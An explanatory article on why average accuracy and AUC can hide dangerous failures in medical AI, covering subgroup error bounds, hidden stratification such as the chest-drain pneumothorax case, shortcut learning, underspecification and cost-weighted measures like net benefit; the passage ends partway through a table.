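# Aggregate and Task-Level Validation of AI for Safety-Critical Use

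## What a test-set average measures and what a safety claim needs

Aggregate validation judges an artificial intelligence (AI) system by its average score on a set of test cases. Task-level validation gathers separate evidence for each use of the system, under the conditions of that use, and compares the result with a limit set for it. The difference matters most where a wrong output can injure someone, as in software that checks scans for signs of cancer, helps fly an aircraft, or drives a car. An average is easy to compute and to compare across systems. How well it supports a claim that a system is safe depends on how the average is calculated and what the claim says.

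### The basic measures

A medical AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past cases (the training data). The model turns a new input, such as a chest scan, into an output, such as a probability of cancer. Developers measure how well it works by running it on a test set, a collection of cases not used in the fitting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advises in its glossary of AI terms that test data should be independent of the data used for training and tuning. Each test case comes with a right answer from a reference standard, which the FDA describes as the best available method for establishing the true state of affairs. The reference standard can be a biopsy or the verdict of a panel of specialists.

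Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the system's answer matches the reference standard, and the error rate is the remainder. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, but they do different harm, so a clinic needs to measure them separately. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system correctly clears (University of Florida, *Understanding Key Classification Metrics*, 2026). Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and the system flags 90 of them along with 45 of the 900 healthy patients. Its sensitivity is 90%, its specificity 95% and its accuracy 94.5%.

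Many models output a score rather than a yes or no, so someone must choose a threshold, the score at which the output counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, so a sensitivity figure means little without its threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. It therefore measures how well the model ranks patients, not how well it classifies them at a particular threshold. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023)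 suggest also examining sensitivity and specificity at each threshold that clinicians might plausibly use.

All these figures come from a sample, and another sample would give slightly different ones. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For an accuracy of 97.9% on 10,000 cases, the interval runs from about 97.6% to 98.2%. It accounts only for random variation between samples. It does not widen if the cases came from hospitals unlike those where the AI will be used, or if the errors all fall on one kind of patient.

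### The average as a weighted sum

Divide a test set into groups that do not overlap and that together make up the whole. Let p_g be the share of cases in group g, and R_g the error rate in that group. The overall error rate R is then

R = Σ p_g R_g

The formula follows from counting. With N cases in all, group g has p_g N cases and contributes p_g N R_g errors, so summing over the groups and dividing by N gives R. A group's influence on R depends on its size and its error rate, but not on how badly an error hurts the patient.

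The formula also fixes how bad any one group can be, given the average. No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. Hence p_g R_g ≤ R, and

R_g ≤ R / p_g

A group reaches this limit when it contains every error in the test set. If the group's share of the cases is smaller than the overall error rate, the right-hand side is greater than 1, and the average places no limit on the group's error rate.

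Take an invented test set of 10,000 scans. Most are routine, some come from a portable scanner that produces poorer images, and 200 show a rare, aggressive cancer. Two models give these results:

| Group | Cases | Model A: error rate | Model A: errors | Model B: error rate | Model B: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine scans | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 0.5% | 45 |
| Portable scanner | 800 | 5% | 40 | 5% | 40 |
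| Rare aggressive cancer | 200 | 40% | 80 | 55% | 110 |
| All | 10,000 | 2.1% | 210 | 1.95% | 195 |

From Model A's accuracy of 97.9% and the sizes of the groups, a reader can work out that the model made 210 errors, but not which groups they were in. The bound limits the error rate to 2.3% on routine scans, which is reassuring, and to 26% on the portable scanner, which is less so. It sets no limit for the rare cancer, because there are only 200 cases and a model could miss all of them with the same accuracy as Model A.

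A developer who chooses by average accuracy will pick Model B, which has the higher average, 98.05%, but misses 30 more of the rare cancers. Its half-point improvement on 90% of the cases lowers the overall error rate by 0.45 percentage points, while its 15-point decline on 2% of them raises it by only 0.30.

In principle, a high enough average could guarantee on its own that a model misses no more than 10% of the rare cancers, but the overall error rate would have to be at most 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.2%. That is 20 errors in 10,000 cases, about a tenth of what either model makes. It is far easier to look at the 200 cancers separately. Model A misses 80 of them, so the 95% interval for its error rate on these cancers runs from roughly 33% to 47%. This estimate is imprecise, as estimates from small groups always are, but even the low end of the interval is well above 10%.

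The average also weights each type of case by its share of the test set, which may differ from its share in the clinic. At a referral hospital where the rare cancer makes up 10% of cases, routine scans 82%, and the portable scanner still 8%, the same error rates would give Model A an accuracy of 94.8% and Model B 93.7%. This reverses the ranking, though neither model has changed. For this reason, Chen and colleagues want test data that represent the population for which the maker intends the device, preferably from several health systems.

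Switching to sensitivity or AUC does not remove the problem, because both are also averages. Sensitivity averages the detection rates for different kinds of disease, weighted by each kind's share of diseased patients. AUC averages over pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, and few of those pairs include a patient with a rare cancer.

Before clipping anything during keyhole removal of the gallbladder, a surgeon should expose the anatomy well enough to be sure which structures to cut, a state known as the critical view of safety. Mistaking one duct for another can cause lasting injury. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) studies software that watches the operation and either confirms the view or asks the surgeon to verify it. The usual method sets the threshold so that the software wrongly confirms, on average, no more than 10% of videos in which the view is inadequate.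 Of the 495 inadequate videos in the training set, 135 (27%) were disputed, meaning that one of the three experts who rated each video had judged the view sufficient. By the bound above, a 10% average allows an error rate of up to 37% in a group of that size.

On the study's 300 test videos, software calibrated in the usual way wrongly confirmed 8 of 39 disputed cases, or 21%. The sample is small enough that a true rate of 10% would still produce a result at least this bad about 4 times in 100. The reference standard is also weakest for these cases, since one expert in three sided with the software. Still, these are the operations in which a surgeon would most want an independent check to be right. In this study, the experts' votes identified the difficult group. Often no label identifies such a group, which is known as hidden stratification, and then nobody can compute its error rate from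 the existing test results.

### What a claim of safe use contains

A test score describes what a system did on a particular set of cases, but a safety claim concerns what will happen to other people and needs more than a score. US law specifies some of what it needs. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* has regulators determine a device's safety for the people its maker intends it for, under the conditions of use on its label, by weighing probable benefit to health against probable risk of injury or illness. The device regulations of the FDA (2012) call for "reasonable assurance", based on valid scientific evidence, that the benefits outweigh the risks for the device's intended uses, meaning the purpose, users, patients and conditions that the maker specifies.

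Neither text gives a number. Statistical practice adds a tolerable rate for each harm and a degree of confidence that the true rate is below it. Chen and colleagues report that developers commonly set a performance goal before the study, then check whether the whole confidence interval, not just the estimate, meets it. Xiang and colleagues include both numbers in their claim that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rate of false confirmation is at most α. They state this limit for disputed videos as well as for the full set.

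A complete claim for the invented cancer detector might be: "When radiologists use the detector as a second reader on scans of adults from fixed hospital scanners, it misses at most 5% of aggressive cancers and raises false alarms in at most 10% of healthy patients, with 95% confidence in each limit." This specifies a use, a population, conditions, a tolerable rate for each of two harms, and a degree of confidence. "97.9% accurate" specifies none of these, and it cannot support the claim until someone separates the aggressive cancers from the other cases and the misses from the false alarms.

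Setting the tolerable rate requires clinical judgment. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends that developers ask clinicians what level of performance safe use requires, tie metric values to consequences such as missed events or delayed intervention, and state which clinical uses the results do not support. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) likewise treats recording failures and the conditions in which a model is unreliable as part of thorough validation. The tolerable rate also depends on the alternative, since a miss rate that would be unacceptable in a system replacing a specialist may be an improvement where no specialist is available.

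The average is still useful if the test set has the same mix of patients as the clinic and every error does about equal harm. R is then the expected rate of harm across everyone the system will serve, which helps a health service compare two systems. Weighing benefits against risks depends partly on totals. The FDA regulations define effectiveness by clinically significant results "in a significant portion of the target population", which leaves room for patients whom the device does not help. Their safety standard is stricter, since the evidence must show the absence of unreasonable risk. A 40% chance of missing an aggressive cancer might well be unreasonable however well the system does on routine scans.

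### Four levels of evidence

Evidence about an AI system can concern the whole test set, a subgroup, a task or a single case. Evidence about the whole test set gives the error rate for one particular mix of cases. A subgroup is a part of the population or of the inputs defined by a recorded feature, such as age, scanner or type of disease. The first three rows of the table above are evidence about subgroups. The overall average can always be calculated from the subgroup results and the groups' shares, but not the reverse, because many different sets of subgroup results produce the same average.

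Task-level evidence is about whether a system does a given job well enough in stated conditions. For example, a cancer detector might be used to move suspicious scans to the front of the queue, with a radiologist still reading every scan, or to rule out cancer, with no doctor looking at the scans it clears. The model and its error rates may be identical in both jobs, but a missed cancer causes some delay in the first and may remove any chance of early treatment in the second. Breaking down the error rates by subgroup, however finely, does not show this difference in consequences.

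A patient needs the system's output to be correct in their own case. The system can attach a probability to its answer. In the FDA glossary's example of good calibration, about 20 of 100 patients whom the model gives a 20% chance of breast cancer should turn out to have it. This probability is more specific to the patient than an accuracy figure, but it is still an average over everyone who received the same prediction.

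The word "task" has two meanings in this field. For a device with a narrow purpose, it usually means a clinical decision, such as whether to recall a patient for a biopsy. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) uses a similar term, "function", for a distinct purpose of a product, which may be all or only part of its intended use. For a general model that can draft notes, answer questions and work out doses, "task" often means one competency among many. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which describes an approach to assessment loosely modelled on how physicians are trained and evaluated. According to the law firm WSGR's summary, developers would test for safety, clinical proficiency and generalizability, using the finished device with its prompts, safeguards and user interface rather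 than the underlying model alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists narrower skills within these domains, such as adjusting a dose to a patient's weight and converting units.

A test can target a narrow competency and still target the wrong one. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, the computer scientist Deborah Raji points out that a benchmark for recalling medical knowledge is very different from one that validates a model for summarising doctors' notes. A competency is also only one part of a decision. Many prescriptions require correct dose arithmetic, but a model that has mastered it can still choose the wrong drug.

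## How a good average can hide a subset where the system fails

The invented test set in the previous section had labels for the scans that showed the rare cancer, so anyone could calculate the error rate for it. Real test sets often have only broad labels. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and part-solid tumours, both deep in the lung and near its edge. A model can detect one kind well and another badly while its sensitivity for "lung cancer" stays high. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied this problem, called hidden stratification, in several image datasets.

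Doctors' accuracy also varies between types of case, but usually in a safer way. *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, by Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, describes a hypothetical radiologist and AI system that each detect 95% of cancers, where 5% of the cancers are a rare, aggressive type. Radiologists spend a disproportionate part of their training on the aggressive type and have a low threshold for diagnosing it, so they mostly miss cancers for which a short delay does little harm. The AI system could miss every aggressive cancer and still detect 95% overall.

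### Four causes

A failure region is a set of inputs on which the error rate is far above the average. Such regions form partly because training, like testing, uses an average. A developer adjusts a model to reduce its mean error over the training cases, and that mean is a weighted sum like the one for R above. A kind of case that makes up 2% of the training set gets 2% of the weight, and the model has few examples of it to learn from.

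Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the effect of rarity on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 60,000 small pictures in 20 broad classes, each split into five narrower ones. They trained a network on only the broad classes, then scored each narrow class separately. Accuracy on the worst narrow class could be more than 30 percentage points below that of its broad class. When they shuffled the narrow labels at random within each broad class, the variation in accuracy between narrow classes shrank by 66% on average, so chance explains only part of it. They then removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training set. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. When they did the same with mountains, accuracy fell 19 points on mountains and 5 points on their broad class.

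Poor labels have a similar effect. In a further experiment, the team kept all the mountain pictures but mislabeled a quarter of them. Accuracy fell from 90% to 73% on mountains and from 87% to 82% on the broad class. Medical labels often come from reports that radiologists wrote for another purpose, and the team suspects that radiologists leave out findings that do not matter to the patient's care. Label errors in the test set also distort the evaluation. If the reference standard omits a finding, detecting it counts as a false alarm and missing it counts as correct.

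The cases in some subsets are hard to see. A faint crack in a bone looks more like an intact bone than like a displaced fracture, so a model can learn to detect the obvious fractures and reach a high average without learning to detect the faint ones. Developers commonly shrink images before giving them to the model, which probably makes the problem worse.

The last cause is a cue that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not part of the disease. Researchers call reliance on such cues shortcut learning. In a study led by Dartmouth Health researchers, models seemed to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer, which a knee cannot show. A skin-cancer network relied on the ink doctors draw around lesions they already suspect. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that the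 ink would be missing if the network saw the lesion before the doctor did. More data from the same clinics would not fix this, and a test set from those clinics would not expose it, because the ink does predict cancer there.

### Looking for hidden subsets in X-rays

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subsets in medical images. In schema completion, experts list the distinct kinds of case within a class before testing and label every test case accordingly. This covers only the subsets the experts think to list, and the list can grow very long. One dermatology dataset had over 2,000 diagnostic categories and still left out some that mattered. In error auditing, an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. This takes less labour, but it depends on what the expert notices, and a rare subset is easy to miss. In algorithmic measurement, software groups similar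 test images and compares the groups' error rates. A person then has to work out what the images in a group with a high error rate have in common.

Schema completion showed that a model with a nearly perfect overall score on hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital did worse on some types of fracture. The model had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, labelled the fractures by location and visibility. Sensitivity was 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% for the 81 cervical ones, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. These rates imply that the model missed about 12 fractures, about 7 of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. Rarity alone does not explain this, because the model found 95.7% of the 29 subtrochanteric fractures, though that figure rests on about one miss.

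The second dataset, MURA, contains X-rays of limbs that radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal. A network trained on 13,942 cases and tested on 714 had an AUC of 0.91. For implanted metal the AUC was 0.98, and for degenerative joint disease it was 0.76. Here the network did poorly on the largest subset, degenerative disease, which made up 43% of the abnormal cases, compared with 11% for metal. Metal is the brightest thing on an X-ray, while worn joints look much like healthy ones, and the radiologists had originally marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this gap would hurt anyone, because degenerative disease is seldom urgent or unexpected. A large performance gap therefore does not always create a large risk, and someone with clinical knowledge has to judge whether it does.

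### A cue that marks the patients already treated

Later researchers have returned most often to what Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in their third medical dataset, CXR-14. This public collection contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions that software extracted from radiologists' reports. The team used a network that reproduced a well-known published model and matched its AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A pneumothorax occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out.

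During an error audit, a radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the test set for drains. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Even at a threshold low enough to flag half of all patients without a pneumothorax, the network missed 15% of the cases without a drain, compared with 1% of those with one. Only 60% of alarms were correct in the group without drains, compared with 90% in the group with them. The team summarizes its medical results as relative differences of over 20% on clinically important subsets, which matches the AUCs here, since 0.94 is 22% higher than 0.77.

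If a patient has a drain, somebody has already found the pneumothorax and begun to treat it, so an alarm adds little. Without a drain, the pneumothorax may be undiagnosed and can threaten the patient's life. The network was weakest on these patients, who needed it most. The average hid this weakness because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, and a hospital that treats its patients promptly will produce a test set like this. The same network would have scored even higher if more of the patients had already been treated.

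It is less certain how much of the gap comes from the drain. Untreated pneumothoraces are often small, and radiologists miss them too, so the two subsets differ in how visible the pneumothorax is as well as in whether a drain is present. The study did not separate these causes. The distinction matters little for safety, since untreated patients go undetected either way, but it would help a developer choose a remedy.

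Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also asked whether software could have found the drain problem unaided. They sorted the test images in each class into two to five clusters, using the network's internal description of each image, and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. On CXR-14, drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, a difference a human reviewer would be unlikely to miss. The method failed on MURA, where degenerative disease was the subset with the worst results but made up similar shares of the two clusters (12% and 8%). They call the technique a first attempt and warn that some subsets may be impossible to distinguish on an image, in which case inspecting images will not find them.

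### A commercial system without the gap

The drain problem can be avoided. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested Annalise CXR, a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, on 2,557 studies from Australia and the United States. Three specialist chest radiologists set the reference standard, with access to the patients' other scans and reports. The test distinguished simple pneumothorax from tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air pushes the organs in the middle of the chest to one side. Each subgroup below lacks something a model might use as a cue: a drain, air under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema), broken bones, or an upright posture.

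| Patients | Simple: cases | Simple: AUC | Tension: cases | Tension: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 0.981 | 49 | 0.997 |
| No chest drain | 65 | 0.986 | 39 | 0.998 |
| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 | 44 | 0.998 |
| No fractures | 130 | 0.979 | 45 | 0.997 |
| Not upright | 64 | 0.968 | 19 | 0.995 |

Seah and colleagues had defined a subgroup as non-inferior if the confidence interval for the difference in AUC stayed above −0.05. Every subgroup passed. For simple pneumothorax without a drain, the AUC was slightly higher than on the full set, and the lower end of the interval for the difference was −0.002. The test was also fair, because no patient in that subgroup had a drain, with or without pneumothorax, so the system had to recognise the pneumothorax by some other sign.

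Seah and colleagues attribute their system's resistance to shortcuts to its training labels. The system had learned to detect drains, fractures and air under the skin as separate findings, so it was less likely to treat them as signs of a pneumothorax. Posture was the only one of the four features that the training labels did not include, and patients who were not upright showed the largest drop, 0.013. Seah and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial, and it is, because a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. Isolating the effect of the labels would require training a second model on the same images without them. The system may also have resisted shortcuts because it was very good at recognising pneumothorax. They acknowledge that shortcuts could be worse for findings that are harder to see.

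The system's developer, Annalise.ai, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it, including one of the three radiologists who set the reference standard. The other two authors, including Oakden-Rayner, declared no interests. The test images came from different patients than the training images but from the same population, so the result does not show how well the system would perform at an unfamiliar hospital.

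The AUC margin of 0.05 was loose for simple pneumothorax. It would have let the AUC fall from 0.981 to 0.931, which would more than triple the share of sick–healthy pairs that the system ranks in the wrong order. The drain result was far inside the margin, so the loose margin does not affect it. A more serious limitation is that AUC does not measure performance at the operating point, the threshold a clinic uses. In the Adelaide hip study, the AUCs for subtle and cervical fractures did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, but the sensitivities at the chosen threshold did. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) reports from earlier work that putting the same slides through another scanner leaves AUC largely stable but shifts the predicted probabilities, so sensitivity at a fixed threshold changes. Seah and colleagues give no sensitivities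 by subgroup, so their result is good evidence that the system ranks untreated patients well but weaker evidence of how many of them it would miss in use.

### Models that score the same and behave differently

D'Amour and colleagues found that two models with the same training data and the same average error can fail on different subsets of cases. Many different models may have nearly the lowest achievable average error on cases from the same source as the training data, such as the same hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return any of these models. A test set from that source estimates only the average error, so it cannot distinguish these models, even if one relies on sound features and another on a shortcut.

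Underspecification differs from the drain problem in CXR-14. The drain helped predict the label, so a model that ignored it would probably have scored worse on average. In an underspecified problem, a sound model would score as well as a flawed one, and an arbitrary choice in training determines which one the developer gets.

To detect this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. They then ran stress tests, which probe a particular behaviour instead of the average. A stress test can score recorded groups separately, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or alter single inputs and observe how the output changes. One experiment used ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their AUCs were close together on the standard test set of 3,712 images but varied more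 on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The smaller sample would not easily explain the increase (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared calibration curves, which plot predicted probabilities against observed rates of disease. Two of the models had nearly identical curves for each familiar type of camera but clearly different curves for the new type.

A second experiment, with ten models for skin conditions, gave weaker results. Accuracy on one skin type varied between models more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03, 798 images), but accuracy on three others did not. In four such tests, chance alone would produce at least one result this extreme about 11% of the time. The authors present these figures as exploratory.

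The retinal result means that evidence about subgroups applies only to the particular trained model that produced it. If a developer retrains with the same data and method, the earlier subgroup results may no longer hold, even if the average is the same. However, when many models share the best average, a developer can choose the one that does best on the worst subset and give up little or no overall performance.

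Larger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. D'Amour and colleagues compared pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Two versions of ResNet-50, a standard network, disagreed on 25% of ordinary photographs and on 51% of photographs of the same kinds of object collected by a different procedure. Two versions of a larger network trained on far more images disagreed on 9% and 25%, respectively.

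### Shortcuts in newer imaging models

Much recent medical imaging work starts from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, often with their reports. Developers then adapt the model to particular tasks. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that these models still rely on shortcuts, though to very different degrees.

The chest drain remains the standard test for failures hidden by a good average. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models that had learned to match X-rays with the text of reports. They used a score based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when the patients with pneumothorax had drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, did not, but it was no better than chance at detecting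 pneumothorax on another dataset. The study also found gaps between age groups, which fall under the testing of named subgroups.

One of the six, MedCLIP, later gave a milder result. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, kept the model fixed and trained small classifiers on its internal representations. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This comparison is a weak test of the shortcut, because the team also divided the patients without a pneumothorax by drain. Within each group, the drain therefore no longer helps to tell sick patients from healthy ones. Subgroup results also depend on accurate subgroup labels, and the drain labels here are doubtful. Software assigned the labels for patients without a pneumothorax and marked a drain in 46% of their X-rays, a surprisingly high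 share for a device that treats the condition. The team inspected five images by eye and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". The share of pneumothorax patients with drains is also uncertain. The study's counts imply 63% for the CXR-14 test set, while Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported 80%.

Editing images avoids some of these difficulties, because the patient stays the same and only one feature changes. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. Radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. The team added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and ran them through four existing models, two of them foundation models. In every model, the added finding changed the scores for the other diseases in the test. For example, adding a lung mass raised the foundation model Ark+'s scores for all the other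 findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because the tool often enlarged the heart when asked for something else, and a model that then reports an enlarged heart is correct. But an enlarged heart does not explain why adding fluid in the lungs raised the score for a hernia. Cooke and colleagues think the models had learned to recognise sick patients in general.

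They then trained their own model on both real and edited images. On held-out images from two of the datasets, its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a comparable model trained only on real images, and on external data it was higher for five of six diseases. But because each edited image contained only one added disease, the new model tended to underrate other diseases whenever one was present.

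In pathology, where models examine stained tissue under a microscope, the usual shortcut is the hospital. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and if one hospital sends mostly cancers and another mostly healthy tissue, a model can use the stain's colour as a sign of cancer. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measured how strongly 20 foundation models tie an image to its hospital. A model represents each image as a list of numbers, so one can calculate how far apart two images lie. For each image, let a be the average distance to the nearest images of the same tissue type from other hospitals, and b the average distance to the nearest images of a different tissue type from the same hospital. The margin is

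(b − a) / (b + a)

The margin is positive when tissue type matters more than hospital, and negative when hospital matters more. Because each image has its own margin, the measure can show failures that an average would hide. On a benchmark of 20,400 images of tumour and normal tissue, 13 of the 20 models had a positive median margin. Virchow2 and CONCH shared the best median, 0.20, yet the hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue type for 13% of images in Virchow2 and 22% in CONCH. In all 20 models, the worst tenth of images had a negative average margin. Grisi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis increasingly coincided, and the models with lower median margins tended to lose more accuracy. The method works only for a confounding factor that someone has recorded, so it would not have revealed an unlabelled chest drain.

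It is unsettled whether larger models are safer in this respect. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of 20 pathology models in which those with more training data tended to be more robust to differences between hospitals, though none was fully robust. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of the same slides digitized on different scanners, in which neither model size nor the scale of training reliably predicted robustness.

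Shortcuts can also be biological. Some pathology models predict from a tissue image whether a tumour carries a particular mutation, which would spare the patient a molecular test. A study of more than 8,000 patient samples, described in the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (2026), found that such models often rely on features that merely accompany the mutation. Mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with microsatellite instability, a fault in DNA repair, so a model can predict a BRAF mutation by detecting the instability. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested the models within a single subgroup, such as only the tumours with the instability. For certain predictions the models scored just over 80%, while the tumour's grade, which pathologists already assess by eye, gave about 75% on its own.

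## Thresholds, prevalence and the unequal costs of errors

Averaging a system's performance over patients also averages over the decisions made about them, so a system with higher accuracy or AUC can still be the worse choice for a particular clinic. The clinic uses its software at one operating point, on a population with its own rate of disease, and a missed cancer there usually does far more harm than an unnecessary recall.

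### Predictive value and prevalence

Sensitivity and specificity describe results in patients whose condition is already known. A doctor has only the result, and wants to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are correct. Both depend on prevalence, the share of tested patients who have the disease:

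PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At 10% prevalence, the test flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so half of the positive results are right. At 1% prevalence, it flags 9 of the 10 sick patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so only 9 of 108 positive results, about 8%, are right. Accuracy is 90% in both cases. At the lower prevalence, a program that labelled everyone healthy would be 99% accurate.

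Breast screening resembles the low-prevalence case. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) covers 32,980 women screened in the Netherlands, of whom 256 (0.8%) were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. The radiologists recalled 769 women and found 210 cancers, so 27% of the recalls were correct. The counts imply that they recalled 559 healthy women, or 1.7% of all the healthy women screened. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, they would have recalled nearly 3,300.

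### The decisions inside accuracy and AUC

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking models by accuracy is equivalent to ranking them by expected error cost when false positives and false negatives are equally costly. The paper also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two general conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, while papers at the health conference favoured AUC. According to *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues), researchers often calculate threshold-based figures at an arbitrary cut-off of 0.5, which rarely corresponds to a real clinical trade-off.

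AUC averages a model's sensitivity over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, weighting each equally, so it requires no choice of threshold. The Dutch radiologists worked at a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Even in the United States, where *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts recall rates at 10–12%, almost nine tenths of that range lies above the rate at which radiologists recall patients. Moving a cancer from the bottom of a model's ranking to the middle can raise its AUC, though a screening clinic would miss the cancer in either position.

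In 2009, the statistician David Hand raised a deeper objection: comparing two models by AUC can mean judging them by different costs. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, its AUC also reflects an average cost of errors over many possible ratios between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, and the model's own scores determine how much weight each ratio gets. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) likens this to using a different measuring instrument for each object. Hand's alternative, the H measure, applies the same distribution of costs to every model.

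Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject the charge that AUC is misleading, because a measure of ranking shouldn't be expected to reflect costs as well. They recommend reporting AUC alongside a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility and a plot of the predicted probabilities. But they agree that no AUC, however high, shows that a model is useful. Dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but patients at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold. Their position seems right, because a safety claim depends on more than how well a model ranks cases.

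They criticise accuracy more strongly because it can fall when a model improves. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Among 894 women, there were 23% more malignancies than the model had predicted. When the team corrected the probabilities, sensitivity at the recommended 10% threshold rose but accuracy fell. A surgeon who uses a 10% threshold has chosen to accept many false alarms to avoid missing a cancer, but accuracy gives each false alarm the same weight as a missed cancer.

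### Net benefit and expected cost

A threshold implies a ratio of costs. Suppose that treating a sick patient brings a benefit B and treating a healthy one does harm H. For a patient whose probability of disease is p, treatment is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)H. The break-even probability t therefore satisfies

t / (1 − t) = H / B

At a threshold of 10%, H/B is 1/9, so the surgeon accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated. Net benefit uses this ratio to put both kinds of result on one scale. With N patients,

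Net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

The formula goes back to 1884, according to *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*. Expected cost starts from the errors instead:

Expected cost = C_miss × (misses / N) + C_false × (false positives / N)

If a miss costs 1 and a false positive costs t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold probability, net benefit equals the prevalence minus the expected cost. The two measures then rank models identically at a given threshold. In practice the rankings can differ, because net benefit is calculated at the threshold that the costs imply, while users of expected cost usually search for the threshold that minimizes it.

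At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery. Using the model instead of operating on everyone would spare 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation but miss 20 malignancies. The threshold counts one missed malignancy as nine unnecessary operations, so the 20 misses are equivalent to 180 unnecessary operations, fewer than the 296 avoided.

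The choice of costs can reverse a ranking. On a benchmark of skin-lesion images, *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) compares standard training with a method that penalizes dangerous errors more heavily. The last two rows below apply the expected-cost formula to the study's counts, without dividing by N.

| | Standard training | Risk-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed malignant lesions | 121 | 56 |
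| False alarms | 176 | 252 |
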